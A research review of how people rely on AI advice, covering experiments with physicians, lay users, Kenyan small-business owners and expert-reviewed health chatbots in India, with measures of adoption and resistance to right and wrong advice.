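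Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, cite a survey in which 51% of 4,000 US consumers reported using AI for financial advice or information, and another in which 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. For their experiment, they had ChatGPT write advice on eight financial decisions, including ones about credit-card debt and travel insurance. They then rewrote each answer in the style of a certified financial planner and again in the style of an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same.

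The 285 US adults who rated these answers found the planner's style clearer and better suited to the situation than the AI's, by a third of a standard deviation. They also worried less that advice in the planner's style was harmful or misleading. Labelling advice as an expert's raised ratings of how much the source knew, even though the researchers had deliberately mislabelled some of the advice. More favourable ratings went with more trust and more willingness to follow the advice. Kapadia and colleagues tested no wrong recommendations, so they could not measure overreliance. But the recommendation stayed the same whatever the style or label, so neither could have helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

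### Two measures of reliance

Ratings of trust do not show what people do when advice contradicts them. For that, an experimenter can ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. Two kinds of case matter. In one, the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, and they should switch. In the other, the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, and they should hold firm. A framework by Schemmer and colleagues calls the two success rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They are easier to remember as *adoption* and *resistance*:

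$$\text{adoption}=\frac{\text{switched to the advice}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}\qquad\text{resistance}=\frac{\text{kept the first answer}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, while someone who decides by coin toss scores about 50% on each. Both sums are about 100%, so a higher sum indicates that a person can tell right answers from wrong ones. An aid that makes people accept more advice without improving that ability raises adoption by about as much as it lowers resistance.

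### Doctors with an assistant that cites sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates in 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA and the passages it cited. CORA is a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook before it answers. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

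The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They adopted right advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, so they did discriminate. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so accepting every answer would have been more accurate. Compared with that approach, the physicians gained 31 answers by resisting wrong advice, but lost 61 by failing to adopt right advice and another six by abandoning a right answer that CORA shared. As in the earlier arithmetic, some discrimination was not enough to beat deference, even for people trained in the field.

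The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported the answer.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians saw support for the advice, they accepted right advice 43 percentage points more often and rejected wrong advice 57 points less often. The two rates summed to 112%, compared with 126% when they saw no support, so perceived support went with slightly worse discrimination between right and wrong advice.

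The passages still gave physicians a real but weak signal of whether CORA was right. When CORA was right and the physician had started out wrong, physicians found support for CORA's answer 71% of the time, compared with 48% when CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right. Physicians who saw support usually followed it. In 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up a right answer of their own.

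A passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it covers the right disease or drug, even though it lacks the fact that would settle the question. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians in their study did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. Lay users would presumably find this even harder, since they would have to know which fact to look for.

These figures do not prove that citations made physicians less resistant to wrong advice. Every answer came with citations, and the researchers did not assign the supportive ones at random. A physician who was already unsure may have been more inclined to see the passages as supportive. The wrong-advice groups are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test, which would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely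 match the topic.

### Citations that nobody opens

The physicians had to rate every passage, but ordinary users seldom look at their sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten of their own questions to a chatbot and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants received links to relevant web pages, and others received links that the software picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

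Citations raised participants' trust in answers even when the citations were random, though random ones raised it less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and checking meant just hovering over a citation number to see the web address. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked answers they already doubted or because they disliked what they found.

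A citation can make an answer seem authoritative even if the reader never opens it, because it implies that a source exists and that anyone could look it up. Ding and colleagues attribute part of the effect to *social proof*, the tendency to take other people's endorsement as a reason for belief. The chance to check is also reassuring in itself. This reassurance is reasonable when a human expert offers references, since inventing them could ruin the expert's reputation, but the software in this experiment faced no such risk.

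Goldman's test for a second opinion also applies to citations. If a system attaches citations to right and wrong answers equally often, readers can't use their presence to tell which kind of answer they have. The citations can then only change how often readers accept answers overall. For citations to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, somebody has to open them, or the system has to withhold them when it finds no support.

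*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, describes a large controlled experiment that seems to point the other way. Citing sources was associated with less overreliance, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in this experiment clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. But the researchers had vetted the sources for accuracy and quality, so anyone who clicked on a link beside a wrong answer could find the right information. Outside the experiment, a chatbot's wrong answer may cite a page that repeats the mistake.

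### Evidence compared with explanations

With an AI's explanation, the reader doesn't have to open a source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with evidence by asking 162 US adults to check 15 answers that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

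The explanation group was fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer compared with 46 for readers of the article. It also accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right. Readers of the article accepted 71.5% and readers of the passages 64.7%. Overall accuracy was 80.8% with explanations, 85.7% with the article and 83.1% with passages, and these differences were not statistically significant. But the averages imply that people with explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, more than twice the share of either other group.

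The experiment made the explanations unusually persuasive. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. They had actually instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. Participants who believed the check was independent had some reason to trust it. The experiment is therefore a fair test of explanations that argue for the answer, which are fairly common, but not of all explanations.

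Warren and colleagues tested explanations when people could also see the evidence. They asked 208 people who were not professional fact-checkers to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty, another also read an explanation of the verdict, and the third group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

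| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues: full article | 91% | 26% |
| Irons and colleagues: three passages | 84% | 19% |
| Irons and colleagues: AI explanation | 98% | 60% |
| Warren and colleagues: evidence only | 73% | 36% |
| Warren and colleagues: evidence and explanation of verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Warren and colleagues: evidence and explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

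Based on the averages from Irons and colleagues, retrieved passages made people a little more sceptical than the full article did, but left the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers at about 65 points. Explanations raised acceptance of both and reduced the gap to less than 40 points, partly because acceptance of right answers was already too high to rise much.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, neither type of explanation made a significant difference to how people used the verdicts, probably because the evidence was so easy to reach. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three participants opened none. But explanations did reduce reading, with 55% and 57% of participants in the two explanation groups opening all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. Since every group had evidence, the study cannot show how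 much it helped people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. The study does suggest that explanations do less harm when people can compare them with the source. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

A citation can also link to the analysis behind an answer. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot made claims about a dataset, and each citation opened a window with the steps and results of the analysis. People who had these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who received no explanation. Program code was less effective at exposing incorrect claims, presumably because it was harder to read. The experiments measured perceived accuracy, not decisions, but this is the clearest case here of an aid that helped people tell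 correct claims from incorrect ones. The citations worked where the supporting analysis was short enough to display and simple enough to follow, conditions that a claim about a count in a table can meet more easily than a diagnosis can.

### Stated uncertainty

A model's output could also include warnings about when to doubt it. The simplest warning is a standing notice, such as the one Schneiders and colleagues found on ChatGPT in August 2024: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Because the same notice appears under every answer, it cannot show which answer is wrong and at best makes people more cautious about all of them.

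*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images with AI advice. The experiment tested three interventions: a persistent disclaimer, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means following right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

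Unlike a disclaimer, highlighting can vary with the answer, so whether it helps depends on how well the model's uncertainty matches its mistakes. Warren and colleagues deliberately removed that match by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts and showing high and low certainty equally often for each. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, so the certainty percentage shown affected how much they accepted even though it didn't indicate whether the AI was right.

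In one of the study's examples, the AI correctly rejected the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it, but the screen showed its certainty as 31%. Anyone who relied on that number would have had reason to reject a correct verdict. The longer explanation of uncertainty listed phrases that raised the AI's certainty and others that lowered it, and some participants found such explanations confusing.

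Hedging in ordinary words did better in an earlier study cited by Irons and colleagues, where first-person hedging phrases reduced trust in an AI and increased users' accuracy. This is possible if the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models cannot reliably express uncertainty. In the psychiatric triage test described earlier, the chatbots' confidence ratings would have reassured a user who followed them when he most needed a warning.

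### Lay users and professionals on the same measures

Irons and colleagues and Warren and colleagues did not record people's own answers before showing them the AI's, so adoption and resistance cannot be calculated for their lay participants. We can still compare how often people accepted right and wrong advice. When CORA contradicted them, physicians accepted right advice 64% of the time and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 35% of the time, a gap of 29 points. Lay participants in Warren and colleagues' study accepted 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, a gap of 38 points.

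These results don't show that lay people are better judges than physicians. The physicians' figures cover only the questions on which they and CORA disagreed, which were probably hard, and the fact-checkers had the relevant evidence in ordinary English. The Oxford trial is a fairer comparison for medical advice. Its users kept roughly 69% of the chatbots' right suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones. That 13-point gap is less than half the physicians' gap, though the Oxford users chose among suggested conditions and saw different models.

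Resistance counts only people who began with the right answer, so it also leaves out a lay user's main disadvantage, which is knowing fewer of the answers to begin with. CORA gave wrong advice in 92 cases. The physicians started out right in 48 of them and kept the right answer in 31, so they ended up right in about a third of the 92. If a lay user resisted just as well but knew the right answer to only a fifth of the questions the AI got wrong, he would end up right in about 13% of those cases. Even if a perfect aid raised his resistance to 100%, he would be right in only 20%, unless he could take the rejected advice to someone who knew the answer.

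## Small-business owners in Kenya with an AI adviser

In a 2023 trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, the advice affected the owners' own income, whereas participants in the Oxford trial and the fact-checking experiments lost nothing if they followed bad advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports no clear effect of an AI adviser on average revenue and profit. But owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

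The researchers recruited owners through an advertisement on Meta's platforms that did not mention AI, partly to avoid attracting people who were especially keen on it. Participants were 26 years old on average, and 53% had finished college. About two thirds worked in food, clothing or farming. Their monthly profits averaged 19,550 Kenyan shillings, roughly $140 at the time. They knew their customers far better than any language model did, so they were not lay users in quite the way patients are. But many presumably had no training in predicting how a discount or an advertising campaign would affect their profits.

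A random half of the owners received a WhatsApp number that connected them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to act as a mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, ask about the business, and then offer three to five strategies that were easy to carry out. An owner could reply with a strategy's number to get another numbered list with more detail. The researchers showed owners how to describe their business in detail when asking a question. They also warned owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to use.

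The control group received links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Otis and colleagues intended the guides as a placebo, because earlier research suggested that sending out such material does not affect business performance. Nothing in the owners' later descriptions of their businesses suggested that they had used the guides.

The researchers asked all participants for their revenue and profit over the past week and the past month, in three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterwards. They capped the most extreme values and combined the four revenue and profit figures into one index, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much businesses in the control group varied. Since 97% of owners completed every survey, dropouts can explain little of the result.

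### Losses for some and gains for others

Otis and colleagues split the owners at the median of their earlier performance and compared those who had the adviser with control owners in the same half, so a struggling business that would have recovered anyway does not distort the comparison. The corrected p-values in the table account for the researchers having run several tests. The confidence intervals are approximate, calculated from the rounded effects and uncorrected p-values.

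| | Effect of the adviser | p-value | Corrected p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | no clear effect | 0.32 | 0.32 | includes zero |
| Below the median before | nearly 10% worse | under 0.005 | 0.02 | 3% to 17% worse |
| Above the median before | over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1% worse to 31% better |
| Gap between the two halves | over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 to 0.35 |

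The loss is smaller than the gain but better established. The adviser also fairly clearly affected the two halves differently, and the raw figures are consistent with this. Before the trial, monthly profits were about 3% more spread out in the adviser group than in the control group. Afterwards they were 22% more spread out, although the two groups' averages differed by only about 1%.

An owner would have found this loss hard to notice. Average monthly profits across the sample rose by about a third over the trial, so an owner whose profits were 10% lower because of the advice could still have seen them grow and credited the adviser. Shopkeepers can count their money, which gives them more feedback than a patient using a chatbot gets, but they cannot see what they would have earned without the advice. The researchers could estimate that difference only because they had a control group.

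### Harder questions, worse answers or worse choices

The researchers' explanation for the split changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Otis and colleagues (December 2023) reported that the adviser improved high performers' results by just over 20% and worsened low performers' by roughly 10%. Their exploratory reading of the WhatsApp logs suggested that low performers did worse because they had asked for help with much more challenging tasks. In a later working paper, they put the effects at just over 15% and about 8%, and attributed the split to how owners selected and implemented the advice. In the published version, they also find that the split came from which advice owners chose to act on, not from their questions or the answers they received.

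Two people read all 4,810 of the owners' messages and picked out 1,450 exchanges about business that were clear enough to classify. GPT-4 then sorted these by topic. The low-performing and high-performing halves asked about much the same topics, at similar length, and sent a median of nine and eight messages respectively. There is little sign that the two groups used the adviser differently, though this does not completely rule out the original explanation, because one question about pricing can be much harder than another.

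The adviser's answers were also similar, averaging 168 words for low performers and 166 for high performers and covering similar topics. The median owner in each half received 15 pieces of advice. In both halves, a word was more likely to appear in an owner's later description of changes to the business if the adviser had used it, even after the researchers controlled for the words in the owner's questions. This suggests that low performers did not simply ignore the advice.

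The owners differed in which advice they chose to follow. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that every owner received generic suggestions, such as advertising or cutting prices, alongside more specific ones. Low performers were more likely to act on the generic suggestions, while high performers found changes that suited their business. For example, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

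The best numerical evidence comes from the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. Among low performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the adviser raised this by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 22). Among high performers, the adviser made no clear difference (−5 points, interval −14 to 5). High performers with the adviser used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than those without it, which suggests they made more specific changes. There was no such effect among low performers.

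High performers in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising at a rate of 55%, more often than low performers did. The adviser raised the low performers' rate to about 53%. If discounts and advertising were bad ideas, successful owners would probably avoid them. It seems more likely that these tactics help only some businesses, or help only when the owner does them well. The trial cannot show whether low performers chose the wrong advice or carried out reasonable advice badly, because the researchers randomised access to the adviser, not which suggestions people followed.

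The researchers also tested seven other possible mechanisms they had specified in advance, including management practices, time management and innovation. None showed a consistent effect, so they turned to the text of the conversations. Poor selection fits the data best, but the researchers began the search that led to this explanation only after their planned tests had failed to account for the split.

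### Advice that looks harmless

One conversation in the paper's appendix shows how ordinary the advice could be. A milk seller in the lower half wrote that the supplier had raised its price, the shop had passed the increase on, and some customers had left. The adviser suggested explaining the increase, adding small gifts, stressing quality, asking customers for patience and offering flexible prices. The seller chose flexible prices and received another list, which included smaller measures, "buy one get one free" days and a free or cheaper extra litre for anyone who bought ten.

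The seller's costs had just gone up, so giving away milk could take much of the profit, even though nothing on that list looks dangerous. Suppose a litre costs the seller 50 shillings and sells for 60. Ten litres bring in 100 shillings of profit, and giving away an eleventh costs 50, so the seller would need twice as many of these orders to earn the same amount. A trader with a wide margin could easily afford the offer, but the adviser never asked what the seller paid for the milk. The conversation does not show whether the seller tried the offer. The seller did try yoghurt after the adviser suggested other dairy products, and reported that it had not worked.

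The appendix also includes a conversation with a more successful owner, who ran a fast-food place beside a minibus terminus. This owner objected that an unusual menu would raise costs and drive away low-income customers. When the adviser recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner pointed out that many were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not apply from day to day. The owner tried one special meal, saw fair returns, and only then asked about changing the whole menu. In this conversation, the owner used knowledge of the business to test the suggestions, which the model could not do. Two conversations are too few to show how the groups differed in general.

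The same suggestion can be good for one shop and bad for another, so this skill is not quite the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Oxford participants had similar trouble picking out relevant conditions from the chatbots' suggestions, but a doctor could at least have checked that list. To check the adviser's list, a business expert would have needed to know the shop's costs, customers and competitors. Testing the model before release would have had the same limitation, since a tester who saw only the text might have rated most of these suggestions as sensible.

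No expert reviewed the advice before owners acted on it. A university ethics board had approved the experiment, but not the individual suggestions. Outside a trial, owners would usually have even less protection, because general advice on how to run a shop rarely requires a licence. Apart from the instructions that shaped the model's answers, the main safeguard was the warning to think carefully. The warning seems to have been least useful to the owners who needed it most, as one would expect if they lacked the knowledge to tell which suggestions would be profitable.

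### How far to trust the result

The main doubt is whether the subgroup result is due to chance, since some group will show an effect if researchers divide a sample in enough ways. Otis and colleagues divided theirs by earlier performance, gender and frequent use of ChatGPT. The effect differed only by earlier performance, and that difference remained significant after a correction for the three tests (p = 0.03). This is respectable evidence, but another trial would be more useful than any further analysis of this one.

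The way the researchers measured performance may also matter. They had planned four versions of the index, two in shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm, which treats equal percentage changes alike. They concentrate on the versions in shillings and give good reasons, including that the other scale is very sensitive to businesses reporting zero revenue. But an index in shillings gives more weight to changes at large businesses, which particularly affects the size of the high performers' gain.

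Owners reported all the revenues and profits themselves. Errors in these reports would create a split only if the adviser changed how people reported, and in opposite directions in the two halves. This could happen if, say, the adviser persuaded struggling owners to keep stricter accounts and they discovered they were earning less than they thought. The survey of management practices, which included questions about record-keeping, found no clear effect of that kind.

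The sources also contradict each other on how many participants already used AI. According to the appendix, 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, but according to the researchers' magazine article, 80% had never used any generative AI tool. If the appendix is right, some control owners may have been getting similar advice from ChatGPT, which would tend to make the measured effects smaller than the effects of actually using an adviser. About one in eight owners with access to the adviser never wrote to it, which would also tend to reduce the measured effects.

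GPT-4 is now a very old model. A current one would probably ask better questions, and it could do the milk seller's arithmetic, but only if it knew the cost of the milk. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how often today's models would cause such losses. A current model would still lack information about the business unless it asked for it or had access to the accounts.

### Helping weaker owners choose

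In their magazine article, the researchers suggest giving the adviser more of that information, including the owner's financial records, so that it can filter out generic advice. They also propose checklists, warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins, and human support for important decisions. A warning on every discount would have the same weakness as a standing disclaimer, because it would discourage good discounts as well as bad ones. A calculation based on the shop's costs would be more useful, since it could show the milk seller that this offer halves the profit on an order.

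David Holtz, one of the trial's authors, told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that could benefit the great majority of people. He said there was some evidence that human coaches can help owners use AI advice. Coaches would again give owners an expert to turn to, but they would also bring back much of the cost of human advice. Holtz estimates that the assistant costs only a few dollars per participant once developed.

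Other researchers have tried training the users. J-PAL's *AI for social good*, an overview from a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, describes ongoing work with small and medium-sized businesses in the Czech Republic. Firms whose workers had learned to use AI in areas such as marketing and financial management increased their profits relative to similar firms. This is encouraging because the outcome measured was profit, but workers in established Czech firms may have little in common with a struggling trader in Kenya.

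*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports a trial of Vantage, an AI tool that entrepreneurship students practised with. The 36 students who used it scored 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for 16 controls, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). A better plan may indicate better judgement, but the study did not measure whether anyone earned more. GPT-4's advice to business owners in Kenya might also have received good marks, but some owners who received it lost money.

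Organisations are already offering similar advisers. *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes SABY, a WhatsApp adviser from the ILO that draws on the same training programme as the control group's guides. By July 2026, 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with it. Tsipursky points out that these figures measure use, and that we would need separate evidence to know whether owners increased their profits or avoided costly mistakes. In the Kenyan trial, low performers sent slightly more messages on average than high performers did, so heavy use is not a sign that an adviser is helping.

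A trial in Uganda may provide better evidence on AI mentorship. According to its registration, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026), it began in October 2025 and will run until the end of 2027.

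## CataractBot and ASHABot in India: health staff who correct the chatbot

Nobody checked the advice that the Kenyan owners received. In India, health staff check the advice from two WhatsApp chatbots built on the same open-source software from Microsoft. CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery, and a doctor or hospital coordinator reviews its answers after the patient has seen them. ASHABot answers questions from village health workers, and nurses see a question only when the chatbot has no answer.

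Both chatbots accept typed and spoken questions and suggest further questions that users can tap. ASHABot works in Hindi. Its users are Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), volunteers with three or four weeks of initial training who do much of India's maternal and child health work. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, interviewed 18 of them, 12 of whom had no education beyond school. ASHAs tapped a suggested question for 59% of their messages, recorded 27% as audio and typed 14%. Users who tap a suggestion don't have to describe the problem themselves, which many people in the Oxford trial did badly, but the suggested question may leave out whatever is unusual about the patient.

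CataractBot works in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on it. Over 24 weeks at an eye hospital in Bangalore, 154 patients and 164 attendants (the relatives or others who accompany them) sent 1,992 messages. The patients were 64 years old on average and the attendants 38. About 84% of these users chose English despite the other options, and three quarters of those who reported their education had a degree.

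### An answer now and a doctor's verdict later

When a patient asks a question, the software searches documents chosen by hospital staff, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the three most relevant passages. If the passages don't contain the answer, the reply is "I don't know". The patient gets a reply in about nine seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it.

Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested CataractBot in a pilot with 49 patients and attendants. They had considered withholding each answer until an expert approved it, as Google's AMIE system does, but discussions with hospital staff convinced them that patients who had to wait would keep phoning the hospital or look online.

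The patient's surgeon receives each medical question with the chatbot's answer, and taps "Yes" or "No" to say whether the answer is accurate and complete. A coordinator does the same for questions about matters such as scheduling and insurance. "Yes" adds a green tick to the patient's message. "No" adds a red cross, and the expert types a rough correction, which GPT-4 uses to write a new answer. The expert never sees the new answer. This saves time but relies on GPT-4 to use the correction properly, which it did in all 60 cases that Sachdeva and colleagues checked. If the surgeon does not respond within three hours, a second doctor also receives the question.

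The table gives the experts' verdicts, as reported by Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*.

| Chatbot's reply | Total | Approved | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, answered | 1,150 | 1,033 | 112 | 5 |
| Medical, "I don't know" | 118 | 32 | 83 | 3 |
| Logistical, answered | 406 | 266 | 62 | 78 |
| Logistical, "I don't know" | 123 | 16 | 62 | 45 |

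According to the earlier report by Sachdeva and colleagues, experts corrected 18.06% of answers, and 76.08% of the corrections added missing information. About half of these additions followed an "I don't know", so the patient knew something was missing. The others filled gaps that a patient could hardly have noticed. Only 7.8% of corrections to medical answers were factual, and those often reflected a doctor's preference. The chatbot made things up in only five answers. When one patient wrote only "Reports?", it replied that the surgical team already had the test reports, although it had no access to patients' records.

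Experts left 1.3% of medical questions unresolved, compared with 25% of logistical questions. Many of these logistical questions came the day before surgery, when patients repeatedly asked about their appointment. Each reply applied to only one patient, so writing it did not reduce the coordinators' future work. In 18 cases an expert rejected the chatbot's answer but never supplied a correction.

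A senior surgeon selects some corrections to add to the chatbot's documents, which can improve later answers. Experts approved 65.6% of answers in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. The added material probably explains some of this rise, but there was no comparison group, and the experts may also have become more lenient.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. During the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the chatbot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it. Doctors also disagreed. One approved advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed this to two weeks. The chatbot then sometimes gave one answer and sometimes the other, and doctors kept correcting it to suit their own preferences.

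### Acting before the correction arrives

Experts took 160 minutes on average to give a verdict. The logs record when they replied, but not what patients did in the meantime. The delay hardly matters for a question about watching television next week. But one attendant in the pilot pointed out that some eye drops are given every two hours, so an answer that takes longer is useless. A patient given the wrong schedule would probably get at least one dose wrong before the correction came.

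Doctors rejected just under 10% of the medical answers (excluding "I don't know" replies), and few of their corrections fixed factual errors, so acting on an answer immediately was usually safe. The danger is a rare wrong answer to an urgent question, and these averages are little help in estimating how often that happened.

The question mark is more useful than a standing disclaimer because it disappears when a doctor approves the answer. The patient only has to judge whether the matter can wait nearly three hours, not whether the advice is right. That judgement is easier, but the man with specks in his eye would have got it wrong. Some pilot participants with urgent questions checked the unverified answer on Google. Four said they trusted the chatbot's unchecked answers less after seeing a doctor correct one, which seems sensible.

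How reliable the green tick is depends on how carefully doctors read the answers. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons to answer 144 questions taken from a patient chatbot. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to change its draft. The surgeons who edited the drafts themselves changed only 34 of the 144. One of them would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he kept the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

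The surgeons did correct some clear errors. One draft denied that cataract surgery involves putting a needle in the eye, and another told patients to fast for six hours when two hours were enough. Other surgeons rated the answers without knowing how each had been written. They considered 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts, so starting from a draft seems to have helped. But nobody rated the unedited drafts, so the experiment cannot show how much the surgeons' review improved them.

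### Nurses who see only the unanswered questions

Ramjee and colleagues designed ASHABot to make fewer demands on experts. Its experts are auxiliary nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training and supervise ASHAs across several villages. ASHABot draws its answers from government handbooks and other documents. When it finds no answer, it forwards the question to several nurses. Once there are at least three relevant replies, GPT-4 combines them, using a majority vote if they conflict, and the ASHA receives the result. If the vote is tied, ASHABot asks more nurses.

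Twenty ASHAs and 15 nurses in Rajasthan used ASHABot for 107 days in 2024. The chatbot could not answer 264 of the 1,612 clinical questions and sent the nurses 6,915 prompts about them. The nurses sent 788 replies, which produced only 19 answers for the ASHAs. Those answers took almost 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere.

The nurses received no pay for this work, and some feared that a written reply would expose their ignorance. They also had no way to ask for details missing from some questions, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn.

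Even when enough nurses replied, their agreement could be weaker evidence than it looked. Two were neighbours who discussed questions and answered them on each other's phones. Goldman's argument about experts who follow one another implies that a second vote adds little if it comes from the same conversation or web page as the first.

### Confident mistakes

The larger gap is that nurses never saw the 1,348 clinical questions that ASHABot did answer. Before the field study, testers from the partner charity, Khushi Baby, had judged 9 of 299 answers (3%) inaccurate. If the rate was similar in the field, the ASHAs received about 40 inaccurate answers. Researchers and charity staff monitored the conversations during the study, but a larger deployment might not have that safeguard.

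Experts at the eye hospital were asked to review every CataractBot answer, so its records show what ASHABot's rule would have missed there. Under that rule, the experts would have received only the 241 "I don't know" replies, 87% fewer than they were asked to review. But they would not have seen 174 of the 319 answers they rejected. Most of those 174 were probably incomplete or not to the doctor's taste, so the number overstates the danger.

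The rule misses so much because "I don't know" means only that the retrieved passages contain no answer, not that an answer is likely to be wrong. If the software mistakes the name of one vaccine for another, it may find a passage about the second vaccine and confidently answer the wrong question. One ASHA preferred to ask her nurse about vaccines for this reason. The software did transcribe the Hindi word for weight as the word for a devotional song, and nurses could answer only because they also received the recording. CataractBot's doctors received only the English transcript, so they could approve a good answer to a question the patient had not asked.

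ASHAs also took the chatbot's "I don't know" replies as a sign that its other answers were reliable, and its welcome messages mentioned a partnership with the state health ministry. If the chatbot and a nurse disagreed, ASHAs were more inclined to believe the chatbot. Their training had told them to consult a nurse when unsure, but that instruction doesn't help when they are confident in the chatbot's answer.

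One ASHA had accidentally given two babies each other's vaccines. ASHABot told her she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have kept visiting both homes to make sure the babies were well. The advice may have been right, but the chatbot had no procedure for telling a nurse about the medical error.

Having nurses review every answer might not solve the problem. ASHABot told another ASHA that iron tablets should be taken in the morning on an empty stomach. She believed they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse agreed with her, but according to Ramjee and colleagues the chatbot was right. ASHAs also valued being able to ask basic or embarrassing questions without their supervisors knowing, so some might stop asking if nurses could read everything. Doctors could review the answers without knowing who had asked, which would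 protect privacy better, but doctors are even scarcer than nurses.

Referral can also depend on signs of danger. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARE-link)* (2026) describes a system for patients with diabetes in which software looks for warning signs in WhatsApp messages and alerts clinicians. This could bring a confident answer about a dangerous symptom to a doctor's attention, if the software recognises the symptom. Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions includes reviews of a random sample of cases. Such reviews do not depend on the AI detecting a problem, but they leave most individual errors uncorrected.

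### The cost in expert time

One of the pilot's doctors estimated that checking a CataractBot answer took 15 to 20 seconds. The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' experiment averaged 28 seconds to read a draft and, if necessary, edit it. At those speeds, the 1,666 verdicts in the large deployment would have taken between 7 and 13 hours, spread over 24 weeks and seven people. This total excludes interruptions and the senior surgeon's work on the documents, but it is still modest for 318 users.

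| | CataractBot | ASHABot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to experts | 1,797 | 264 |
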